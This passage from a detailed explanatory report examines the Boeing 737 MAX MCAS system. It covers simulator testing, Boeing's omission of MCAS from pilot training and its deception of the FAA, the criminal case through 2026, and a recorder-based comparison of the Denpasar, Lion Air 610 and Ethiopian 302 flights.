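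The House committee treats the delay as a real failure to respond in time, though "scenario" could also suggest that someone delayed on purpose to see what would happen. The committee's reading is likelier, because the engineer went on to ask in the email whether pilots in general would recognize the runaway quickly enough. The loss of the aircraft, however, was the pilot's judgment. He rated the condition as catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding, and that rating did not require the simulator to crash.

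The 10 seconds also ran until the pilot used the cutout switches, and he may have noticed the problem and started pulling on the column well before that. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 3-second assumption, which was about how soon a crew would start to respond.

At the MCAS rate, a 10-second runaway would move the stabilizer 2.7 degrees. In the original design, MCAS could command only 0.6 degrees at a time, so a single command triggered by a false vane reading could not have caused this runaway. That would have required a fault that moved the stabilizer past the MCAS limit. After the 2016 change, a single vane failure could cause a 2.5-degree movement, but only at low speed, where pilots had rated an even larger movement as minor.

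Ten seconds was dangerous in 2012 only because the aircraft was flying fast in a steep turn. Aviation Week describes 10 seconds as a general limit beyond which certain failures count as catastrophic, but the hazard classes are defined by a failure's effects and contain no such time limit.

The result was still a good reason to test more pilots before relying on a quick response, because a professional test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to reach the right switches in a session arranged to study this failure. Boeing instead repeated the finding in six coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018, all based on that one observation. At least four employees whom Boeing had authorized to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets, but Boeing could find no record that anyone had shared them with the agency.

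Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for his interview. He said he had always known a runaway would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene, which is true of many failures. The 2012 session raised the separate question of how many pilots would intervene in time, but two pilots were far too few to answer it.

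After the Lion Air crash, the FAA nevertheless estimated how many crews would react in time. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, described the estimate at a hearing. He said the agency had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its emergency directive and react within 10 seconds to the many alarms. One slow test pilot cannot refute that estimate, especially because the directive had since told crews what to look for. But Boeing's development tests could not support it either, because they had left out the alarms.

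### Simulations after the crashes

Investigators tested the sensor failure that earlier simulations had left out in Boeing's engineering simulator from 3 to 6 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. The team came from KNKT, the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and Indonesia's aviation regulator. They reproduced the departure from Jakarta in similar weather and simulated a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane, so that the warnings appeared along with the stabilizer movement.

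The outcome depended heavily on what the crew did:

- **Leaving the flaps out.** Crews kept the takeoff flap setting, so MCAS could not act. They completed the checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes and returned to land without significant difficulty.
- **Following the Denpasar crew.** MCAS made the aircraft harder to fly, but it remained controllable as long as the crew countered each activation with electric trim. The runaway stabilizer procedure then solved the problem.
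- **Following the accident crew.** Crews first countered MCAS and then deliberately trimmed too little. The mistrim built up until pulling on the column could no longer hold altitude.

In the accident scenario, repeated MCAS activations took up more and more of the participants' attention, and the recreated calls from air traffic control distracted them. They struggled to get through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and being unable to finish it added to their workload. They also noticed that asking the controller for the aircraft's altitude could convince a crew that a faulty altimeter was correct, because the altitude on the radar display almost certainly comes from the aircraft itself. A test that only moves the stabilizer would not reveal problems like these.

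The team also flew runs to feel the force on the column. Holding it took significant force after one activation. After two full activations with no corrective trim, one participant called it "too heavy". The House committee's report presents this as the investigators' general finding, but KNKT attributes it to that one person. Even allowing for differences in speed and loading, the force that participants described as significant after a single activation fits poorly with Boeing's 2016 rating of minor.

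These sessions undermined the judgment that several activations were no worse than one. The reasoning behind it held for crews who trimmed fully but quickly failed for crews who did not. On 17 December, less than two weeks later, Boeing presented its review of MCAS to the FAA. In its slides, Boeing repeated the 2016 judgment and said it had found no violation of process in how it had reached that judgment.

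In further simulator sessions for the Ethiopian investigation in December 2019, crews found it instinctive to use ample electric trim against MCAS. This is the best simulator evidence for Boeing's expectation that pilots would trim away a heavy column force, but by then two crashes had made MCAS well known among pilots. The response also came less readily on Ethiopian 302 itself, where the captain countered only part of the first MCAS movement, according to the NTSB.

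### What prepared pilots cannot show

Participants in KNKT's simulator tests knew which fault was coming and had instructions on how to respond. This was appropriate for tests meant to help KNKT understand the two Lion Air flights. But because the participants were prepared, their success with the runaway stabilizer procedure shows that it worked and is very weak evidence of how many crews would have thought to use it. Their difficulties also do not show how often an unprepared crew would lose control.

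Boeing's test pilots were also a poor stand-in for airline crews because they assess failures for a living and came to the simulator to rate this one. An airline crew taking off has no reason to think about the stabilizer, and most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. The test pilots should, if anything, have been faster than airline crews, which makes the response of more than 10 seconds more worrying than it looks.

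The NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams gives some idea of how much expectation matters. Its 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot met the emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected emergencies were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

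The variation especially undermines the idea of a "typical" reaction time. A safety assessment has to cover slow crews as well as average ones, and testing a handful of prepared pilots who behave alike will make slow crews look rarer than they are. The study does not provide a failure rate for MCAS because it included only 18 pilots and none of the emergencies involved repeated stabilizer movement. It probably also understates the effect of surprise, because pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong.

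## What pilots were told, and why MCAS was left out

When airlines began flying the 737 MAX in May 2017, their pilots' manuals and training did not describe MCAS. The FAA had agreed to this omission at Boeing's request, but the officials who decided on pilot training had an outdated description of the system.

### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Before a US airline may fly a new version of an airliner, one group of FAA officials decides whether the aircraft is airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training its pilots need. For the MAX, the Aircraft Evaluation Group compared the aircraft with the 737 Next Generation and set the differences training, which pilots qualified on the older version must complete before flying the newer one. It published its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also specified information that Boeing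 had to put in manuals and training materials. Pilots might therefore never read about a system that the group left out of the report.

Differences training has five levels, from A, the least demanding, to E. Boeing described how the level affected airlines' costs in a statement of facts it agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2021, when prosecutors deferred a criminal charge against the company. A pilot could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, anywhere in the world. Level D generally meant traveling to a full-flight simulator, a machine costing millions of dollars, and the airline could lose the revenue the pilot would otherwise have brought in. If its pilots needed only Level B, an airline that already flew 737s would therefore save a lot by buying the MAX instead of switching to another manufacturer.

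Boeing made Level B a design objective for the MAX. In November 2014, one of the technical pilots responsible for supplying the FAA with training information wrote to another that "nothing" could jeopardize it. The other, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, wrote in December that if Level B were lost, he would be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars". (The statement of facts calls him Boeing Employee-1, but his job and career match those of Mark Forkner, whom prosecutors later put on trial.) The cost could have been higher. *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, from CBS News, says simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft, or as much as $100 million on an order of 100.

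A paragraph about MCAS in the manual would not in itself have required simulator training, because pilots could read it as part of Level B training. But Boeing risked having the FAA examine training more closely because of a new flight control function. Both technical pilots understood that differences in flight controls were especially important to the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

### From a warning light to "speed trim"

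Boeing at first considered a warning light for MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a November 2012 design memo with a mock-up of the light, which would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. It would not have warned of a false activation, but every MAX pilot would have learned of MCAS because they would have had to know what the label meant. Boeing dropped the idea. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, later testified that the existing warning light for the Speed Trim System covered the function.

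In May 2013, employees working on the MAX discussed how to describe the software. One of them summarized the meeting in an email on 7 June, warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". The email is the clearest early evidence of a commercial motive. It shows how Boeing wanted to present MCAS, but it does not show that anyone believed pilots would need to know about the software and decided not to tell them.

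It was also technically correct to describe MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, as the committee accepts. But the description did not mention that MCAS trimmed faster or that the column cutout did not stop it, the differences that mattered most to a pilot.

Engineers discussed the warning light again in May 2014. According to an email about the meeting, a failure of MCAS would be minor with a cockpit warning and major without one. The writer asked whether Boeing could do without a warning: "after all, what would the crew do?" The question was reasonable for a loss of MCAS, which would only have left the column lighter in a maneuver the crew were unlikely to fly. For a false activation, the obvious answer was to retrim, which Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew to do.

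In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees briefed the Aircraft Evaluation Group. They described MCAS, accurately at the time, as a system that could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, well outside normal airline flying.

### The request of March 2016

On 30 March 2016, the MAX program's senior leaders approved the redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds. Within hours, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual, the pilots' book of systems and procedures. The FAA agreed, and also accepted Boeing's proposal to remove it from the differences tables, which list how a new version differs from the old one and what training each difference requires.

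The committee's source for the request is an email from Forkner, which its footnote dates 3 March. This is probably a misprint for 30 March. If 3 March is correct, the request came almost four weeks before the redesign was approved, and the timing is not suspicious.

Even with the later date, the timing does not show that Forkner knew about the redesign, and a message he wrote that November suggests he did not. But Boeing as a company knew about both the redesign and his request to omit MCAS. Its managers had just approved letting the system act at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, while Forkner, its chief technical pilot, apparently still thought it was confined to an extreme turn.

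Boeing told some of the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but it did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group. According to the statement of facts, the group learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash, so the airworthiness staff apparently had not told it either. Boeing had the duty to inform the group, but the way the FAA divided the work made it easy to miss that the group had not been told.

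### How MCAS disappeared from the training report

On 16 August 2016, the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally set the MAX's training at Level B, assuming Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. On 10 November, while discussing another part of the flight controls, Forkner wrote that going back to regulators with a new difference would be "a huge threat to that differences training determination."

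Five days later, Forkner noticed MCAS operating at low speed while he was flying a MAX simulator. He told the other technical pilot in a chat that it was "running rampant in the sim on me" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. This exchange is good evidence that neither man had known about the redesign. It is also strong evidence that both now realized the FAA had the wrong information, although Forkner was partly relying on what a simulator engineer thought was happening.

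According to the U.S. Department of Justice's agreed statement, a senior engineer then confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could activate outside high-speed wind-up turns. The Aircraft Evaluation Group sent Boeing a draft of its training report on 17 November. Boeing returned it on 22 November with Forkner's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope". On 17 January 2017 he reminded the group to delete the reference, describing MCAS as "way outside" the envelope.

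The group deleted MCAS from its report and published it on 5 July 2017, with training set at Level B. By then, Malindo Air of Malaysia had been carrying passengers on the MAX for about two months.

Boeing later admitted that the two pilots had withheld what they knew in order to protect Level B. Forkner contested the fraud charge, and a jury acquitted him. With accurate information, the group might have required simulator training, or it might have restored MCAS to the report and kept Level B.

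### Boeing's case for leaving MCAS out

Boeing had better reasons for the omission than its employees' emails suggest. MCAS worked in the background, without pilots switching it on or monitoring it, and Boeing did not expect airline crews to fly the maneuvers it was designed for. An airliner has many such functions, and a manual that described them all would be harder to use in an emergency. If the stabilizer moved wrongly, pilots already had the runaway stabilizer procedure, which they could follow without knowing the cause.

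Boeing could also point to a US regulation, 14 CFR 25.1585(b), which bars the approved flight manual from including information or procedures that are not under the crew's control.

Boeing also denies hiding the system. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it "new". The committee agrees that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, but concludes that the company tried to draw attention away from it. The letter is compatible with what Boeing admitted four months later, because Boeing could have disclosed that MCAS existed while concealing how widely it operated.

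The claim that pilots were unlikely to encounter MCAS holds only when the system works properly, because it was designed to activate in unusual maneuvers. A bad reading from an angle-of-attack vane could also trigger it on an ordinary departure, so an airline pilot was probably more likely to encounter MCAS through a sensor failure than through a maneuver it was designed for.

The regulation is also weaker support than it first appears, because it governs the approved flight manual, and Boeing removed MCAS from the crew's operations manual and training as well. Boeing had also put a false activation in a moderate hazard class because it expected crews to control it. The company could answer that crews had no control over the normal operation of MCAS but could control a failure with an existing procedure. That answer is consistent, but Boeing's case then depends on whether crews would recognize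 the failure as one the procedure covered.

Without a description of MCAS, pilots did not know how a false activation differed from the continuous runaway they had learned to expect. Boeing included the 5-second restart in a bulletin to pilots eight days after the Lion Air crash, so by then it evidently considered it useful to them.

If pilots correct any wrong stabilizer movement whatever its cause, as Boeing assumed, they gain little from a description of MCAS. But Boeing had not tested that assumption with a simulated sensor failure, and leaving out the description made the assumption less likely to hold. Three months after the crash, Boeing still maintained that its reason for omitting MCAS was valid.

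Telling pilots about MCAS might not have saved either aircraft. The Denpasar crew recovered without having been told, and the Ethiopian crew crashed four months after Boeing disclosed the failure. The evidence does support the more limited conclusion of Indonesia's KNKT that the lack of guidance made it harder for crews to respond properly.

### The AOA DISAGREE alert

Boeing also delivered most MAX aircraft with a warning that did not work. AOA DISAGREE is a message that should appear on the pilots' main displays when readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended it to be standard on every MAX, as it was on the previous generation. But the display software activated the message only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, an optional extra that about four-fifths of the fleet did not have.

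Boeing's engineers found the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company decided that the missing alert did not affect safety, planned to fix it in a later software update, and kept delivering aircraft. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

The two vanes on Lion Air 610 differed by about 20 degrees, so a working alert would have appeared. It may not have helped the pilots much in the air, because the message does not identify the faulty vane, and a crew that had never heard of MCAS had no reason to connect a vane with a moving stabilizer.

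KNKT nevertheless lists the missing alert as a contributing factor, mainly because the crew of the Denpasar flight could have reported an alert after landing, giving mechanics a direct clue to the miscalibrated vane before the aircraft flew again. This argument is more convincing than one based on the pilots' response.

Boeing's judgment that the alert was unnecessary might have been reasonable for an older 737, which had no MCAS. On the MAX, that judgment left pilots without the most direct warning of the fault that could trigger MCAS, a system Boeing had separately decided to omit from the manual.

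### What pilots learned after the Lion Air crash

Boeing and the FAA sent out three documents in the two weeks after the crash on 29 October 2018. Only the last named MCAS.

| Document | What pilots or airlines could learn from it | MCAS named? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's operations manual bulletin, 6 November | A false angle-of-attack reading could cause nose-down trim for up to 10 seconds at a time. Electric trim could stop and reverse it, but it could restart 5 seconds after the pilot released the switches. Crews should use the runaway stabilizer procedure. | No |
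| FAA emergency directive 2018-23-51, 7 November | Airlines had to add the fuller runaway stabilizer procedure to the flight manual within three days, with a list of the warnings that could accompany the movement. | No |
| Boeing's message to operators, 10 November | MCAS existed, and moved the stabilizer nose-down in steep turns and near a stall. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. | Yes |

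The bulletin contained much of what a crew most needed to know. It described the repeating pattern that distinguished the failure from an ordinary runaway. It also warned that the stabilizer could reach its limit unless the crew fully countered the movement and used the cutout switches, both of which pilots could do without knowing the name MCAS.

A pilot who read only the bulletin and the directive would not have learned that Boeing had given the MAX a new function, or what it was for. Both documents made the problem look like an old failure with a familiar remedy. The message to operators corrected that impression and explained that the function operated with the flaps up. But Boeing sent the message to airlines, so pilots depended on their employers to pass it on.

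In the two documents, Boeing and the FAA also listed AOA DISAGREE as a possible sign of the failure, noting that the alert applied to aircraft with the optional indicator. Pilots without the indicator could infer that they should not expect the alert.

Boeing was less open with the FAA's training officials. Forkner's former colleague, who had succeeded him as chief technical pilot that July, told one of them that he had not known about MCAS's wider range. He also caused Boeing to give a presentation claiming that the company and the Aircraft Evaluation Group had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS, without revealing the 2016 chat. Boeing later admitted in its statement for the U.S. Department of Justice that this was misleading.

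Ethiopian Airlines distributed the bulletin and directive to its pilots. After flight 302 crashed in March 2019, the airline said it had briefed its pilots on the directive and incorporated it into their manuals. The American NTSB and France's accident investigator, the BEA, later objected that distributing the documents did not show that pilots understood them. The NTSB faulted the airline for not ensuring that its crews were prepared to respond as Boeing and the FAA had described.

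That criticism seems fair, because a pilot who has received a bulletin may still be unable to apply it minutes after takeoff with the stick shaker going. But it also applies to Boeing and the FAA, which had chosen a bulletin and a manual revision as the remedy. The directive required no simulator practice, and the FAA's estimate that 99 out of 100 crews would respond in time also depended on pilots' unverified understanding of the bulletin.

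### What Boeing admitted

On 7 January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the work of the Aircraft Evaluation Group. They did not charge the company with causing the crashes.

Prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, promising to seek dismissal of the charge if Boeing met certain conditions over three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty.

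Boeing admitted that its two technical pilots had knowingly deceived the FAA group from November 2016, and it accepted responsibility for their acts. It also agreed that the facts proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. These admissions are significant, though Boeing made them in a negotiation in which it gained by avoiding a trial. They are also fairly narrow, because Boeing attributed the deception to the two pilots and not to the managers who had approved the MCAS redesign.

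Boeing promised not to publicly contradict the statement of facts. That promise did not bind its current or former employees in their own cases, so Forkner could still dispute the same events.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

A federal grand jury indicted Forkner later in 2021. He originally faced six charges, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, but only four counts of wire fraud remained by trial. Prosecutors alleged that he misled the FAA about how much training MAX pilots would need. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS, and that he was a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials.

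CBS News reported that Forkner's trial had less than three days of testimony and a single defense witness. Forkner did not testify. The jury deliberated for less than two hours before finding him not guilty on all four counts. The U.S. Department of Justice recorded the acquittal, dated 23 March 2022, in an update to *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

The defense argument explains Forkner's mistaken briefing in 2015 better than it explains his emails after the simulator session. But prosecutors had to prove that he intended to defraud, and a few informal messages, one of which included the word "unknowingly", could reasonably leave a jury in doubt. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, though one juror told reporters that the matter was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying.

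A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud, which meant only that the government had not proved its case against him. Boeing's admissions, which covered much the same events, remained in place, so the company still could not publicly deny that its employee had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged no other Boeing employee.

### The end of the case against Boeing

The victims' families challenged the 2021 agreement, which had been made without consulting them. In October 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the trial court ruled that more than a dozen relatives and representatives of the dead were crime victims because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. This was the closest the case came to a ruling on what caused the crashes, but the court was deciding who had rights under a victims' law and had not tried Boeing. Boeing pleaded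 not guilty in January 2023, although its earlier admissions still stood.

In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Prosecutors said the company had failed to properly extend its anti-fraud controls to manufacturing and quality, an alleged breach unrelated to MCAS. Boeing and the department proposed a plea agreement in July 2024, but the court rejected it that December.

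Boeing and the U.S. Department of Justice reached another settlement in May 2025. In the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again accepted the facts about the deception and acknowledged that they amounted to criminal conspiracy. Prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charge. Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

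Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the flying public, but said he had no authority to reject it.

The families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights in reaching the 2025 agreement. The court also held that it lacked jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

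Two background remarks in the opinion could mislead readers. The judges described the settlement as $1.1 billion "in fines", but that total includes the families' compensation and Boeing's spending on its own programs. They also attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The outcome of the appeal did not depend on what caused the crashes, and accident investigators have identified several other causes.

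The court refused in May to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). As of 1 September, payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to start (Ryan 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Each victim's estate is entitled to an equal share of about $1.28 million.

As of late 2026, no US court had convicted Boeing or any of its employees of a crime over MCAS. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if they determine that Boeing has breached the 2025 agreement, which has a two-year term.

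## What the recordings of three flights show

Three airline crews faced false MCAS activations: Lion Air 043 from Denpasar, Lion Air 610 the next morning, and Ethiopian 302 four months later. Flight recorders logged the stabilizer's position, the automatic trim commands and the pilots' trim inputs, which makes it possible to compare Boeing's assumptions about pilots with what these crews did.

At the start of all three flights, the left angle-of-attack vane read too high, the captain's stick shaker started around liftoff, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. Trim positions below are in units on the cockpit scale, where a lower number means more nose-down trim.

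### The Denpasar flight

Lion Air 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 22:20 local time on 28 October 2018. Mechanics had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor that evening. An engineer explained the repair to the captain, who mentioned it when he briefed his crew. A third pilot, an off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX, rode in the cockpit's spare seat.

The replacement vane read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments, and concluded that his own were wrong. At about 1,800 feet, with the flaps coming up, the first officer engaged the autopilot. The autopilot stayed on for about a minute and kept MCAS from acting during that time.

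Once the autopilot disengaged, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds and the first officer trimmed back. The cycle then repeated. As the captain reached for the checklists, the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to retrim.

The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer released the trim switches. He decided this was a runaway and set the cutout switches. He remembered three automatic movements before the first officer complained that he could no longer hold the column. KNKT counts 12 activations, over about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, before the switches stopped them at 22:28:08. By then the aircraft was climbing through about 10,000 feet.

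A few minutes later the captain restored power to the trim motor. The nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Restoring the power was risky but confirmed his diagnosis. He then flew on to Jakarta, because none of the three checklists he had completed included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Of the 27 crews in Boeing's records who had a stick shaker running after takeoff in a 737, 18 had turned back and only five had continued to their destination.

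### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at 06:20 the next morning with the same 21-degree error. This captain kept control himself, so the pilot flying had the faulty displays and the shaking column. The crew was in difficulty before MCAS activated. By then the first officer had reported a "flight control problem" to the controller, and the captain had asked him to take over. The first officer answered "standby".

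MCAS first acted at 06:22:33, the moment the flaps were fully up. In 10 seconds it moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain pulled on the column within 2 seconds but did not use electric trim until the movement had ended. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

Eight seconds into that first activation, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them kept MCAS from acting for about two and a half minutes, but neither pilot could have known that the flaps were protecting them. The crew then retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS started again in the same second that they finished retracting.

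Over the next five and a quarter minutes, the captain countered 21 activations. The times in KNKT's chronology add up to roughly a minute and a half of nose-down movement by MCAS and two minutes of nose-up trim by the captain. His corrections usually returned the stabilizer to between 5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. In the last minute before he handed over control, two corrections reached only 4.5 and 4.8 units, so he may have been starting to undercorrect.

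Meanwhile, the first officer was busy with the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took him more than three and a half minutes to find after the captain first called for its memorized steps. The checklist could not have helped much. The crew was supposed to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was "in trim and stabilized", which it never was, and to distrust a reading that was off by more than 20 knots, but the readings on the two sides differed by only about 15. The controller, who did not regard a flight control problem as an emergency, also gave the crew eight heading changes.

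At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention that he had been trimming nose-up every few seconds. The first officer accepted control at 06:30:54, with the trim at 5.4 units, and the recording ended a minute later.

| MCAS activation began | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by the first officer | Lowest trim position | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
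| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | Not given | Not given |

The first officer trimmed for a total of 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed for about 24 seconds and at a faster rate. His pull peaked at 103 pounds, well above the 75-pound certification limit, but the aircraft still descended. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitudes, answered that it was okay.

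KNKT concludes that the captain had learned to hold the trim switch through training or experience, and that the first officer had not. The first officer's training records support this, because instructors had repeatedly noted that he had trouble flying by hand. But the captain had also had more than eight minutes to learn how this aircraft was behaving, and he told the first officer none of what he had learned. KNKT could not establish why. He may have been too busy to mention the trim, been unaware of how much he was using it, or thought the need for it was obvious.

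### Ethiopian 302

About 10 seconds after the nose lifted on takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right vane's. The BEA believes a foreign object, most likely a bird, broke the left vane. Ethiopia's investigators blame an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production.

The larger error had two effects besides disrupting the stall warning, according to the Ethiopian investigators' final report of December 2022, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. A computer calculated a minimum safe speed for the captain's side that was above the aircraft's maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The autothrottle also never reduced takeoff thrust to climb thrust, as it should have. It gave no warning of this, and neither pilot mentioned it.

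The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and it engaged at about 1,000 feet above the ground. For 33 seconds it lowered the nose to accelerate toward the false minimum speed, moving the trim one unit nose-down, from 5.6 to 4.6. The aircraft was therefore already descending before MCAS activated.

The autopilot had disconnected, and the captain was already pulling back on the column with 50 to 75 pounds of force when the flaps came fully up and MCAS activated. It moved the stabilizer to 2.1 units in 9 seconds. His pull rose to 100 to 125 pounds, which barely kept the aircraft level, and he trimmed nose-up for only 2 seconds. Boeing had expected pilots to be able to counter a single activation with the column alone. The force passed the 75-pound limit during the first activation, though the autopilot's earlier trim and the high speed accounted for part of that force.

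Five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS activated again and moved the stabilizer to 0.4 units, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. A ground-proximity warning sounded. The captain called out to cut the trim, then asked the first officer to trim with him, and held his own switch for 9 seconds. This undid the second activation but not the first, and left the trim at 2.3 units.

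The first officer asked whether to use the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the first officer set them. This was about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, based on the sum of the recorded intervals. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots, less than 2,000 feet above the ground, and the captain was pulling back with 80 pounds of force. When MCAS gave its next command, the stabilizer did not move.

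The switches had stopped MCAS but had also left the stabilizer fixed about 2.7 units away from a trimmed position. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling back hard on the control columns. The aircraft climbed when both pulled and tended to sink when only one did. With takeoff thrust still set, it accelerated to between 360 and 375 knots, setting off the overspeed warning.

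The captain asked the first officer to try the trim wheel, and the first officer strained at it for about 4 seconds before reporting that it was not working. Each unit of trim takes 15 turns of the wheel, so a full correction would have taken about 40 turns. Investigators later tried the wheel on a Boeing test rig that could reproduce a mistrim of only 1.5 units at 340 knots. The forces on the accident flight would have been significantly higher.

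The Ethiopian investigators blame the stiff trim wheel on the captain's pull on the column, which loaded the tail, rather than on speed. In their simulator trials, a pilot could barely turn the wheel once at either 340 or 220 knots. The NTSB, in comments that AeroInside also quotes, maintains that excess speed raised the forces on both the wheel and the column. The trials show that slowing down would not have freed the wheel while the captain was still pulling. They do not rule out an effect of speed, because the wheel could be very hard to turn at both speeds and still be stiffer at one of them. Boeing suggested in its training manual that pilots relieve the load on the tail before turning the wheel, but that meant easing the pull and letting the nose drop while the plane was close to the ground.

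At about 13,800 feet above sea level, the captain said "pitch is not enough" and asked the first officer to "put them up". The voice recorder picked up a sound like the cutout switches returning to normal. Electric trim worked again, and the captain used it twice, for one second each time. His earlier 9-second input had moved the stabilizer 1.9 units, so a full correction would have taken about 13 seconds. Five seconds after he released the trim switch, MCAS moved the trim for the last time, from 2.3 to 1.0 units. The nose eventually dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots.

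The US investigators found no evidence of why the pilots restored the power. The Ethiopian investigators said the pilots did so because they could no longer bear the force and were looking for any other way to relieve it. That fits the captain's words and the sequence of events. The Denpasar captain had also restored power, but he had much less mistrim and used the switches again as soon as the movement returned.

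### Assumed and actual responses

The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never in the way Boeing had assumed. The table shows their responses for each step that Boeing expected.

| Step | Boeing's assumption | Denpasar flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pull on the column | Within 3 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds | Under 2 seconds | Captain already pulling |
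| First electric trim | Immediately, to relieve the force | After a 10-second movement | About 11 seconds after the movement began | About 12 seconds after the movement began |
| Forces fully trimmed out | Every time | Not consistently | Largely by the captain, not by the first officer | No |
| Runaway procedure identified | Yes, if the movement was continuous | After 12 activations | Never | After two activations, then reversed |

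Pilots on both Lion Air flights pulled on the column as quickly as Boeing had assumed in its much-criticized 3-second figure. Boeing also assumed that pilots would then promptly trim the force away, but on all three flights MCAS had finished its first full movement before anyone used electric trim.

KNKT considers the pilots' delay in using the trim switches understandable because they were responding to what they felt, with no indication of MCAS itself. When the nose dropped and the column grew heavy, they pulled back, as any pilot would. On older 737s, pulling back would also have stopped the trim. The force on the column became a reason to retrim only after it had built up.

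The heavy column was also a poor clue that MCAS had acted, because a false angle-of-attack reading makes another system stiffen the column, as it would near a real stall. On Ethiopian 302, before MCAS had acted, this raised the average force by about 25 percent compared with the aircraft's earlier takeoffs. With the stick shaker also active, a pilot could easily take the extra force for part of the apparent stall.

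When pilots did trim, they often pressed the switch only as long as they would on an ordinary flight. The Ethiopian investigators note that a normal press lasts 2 to 3 seconds. The Ethiopian captain's first press lasted 2 seconds, and most of those by the Lion Air first officer lasted 1 or 2. These presses were far too short to counter MCAS, and each one reset the system. Boeing had assumed that pilots would judge how long to keep trimming from the force on the column. The Lion Air captain seems to have done this, but the other two pilots kept pulling against forces they could have trimmed away.

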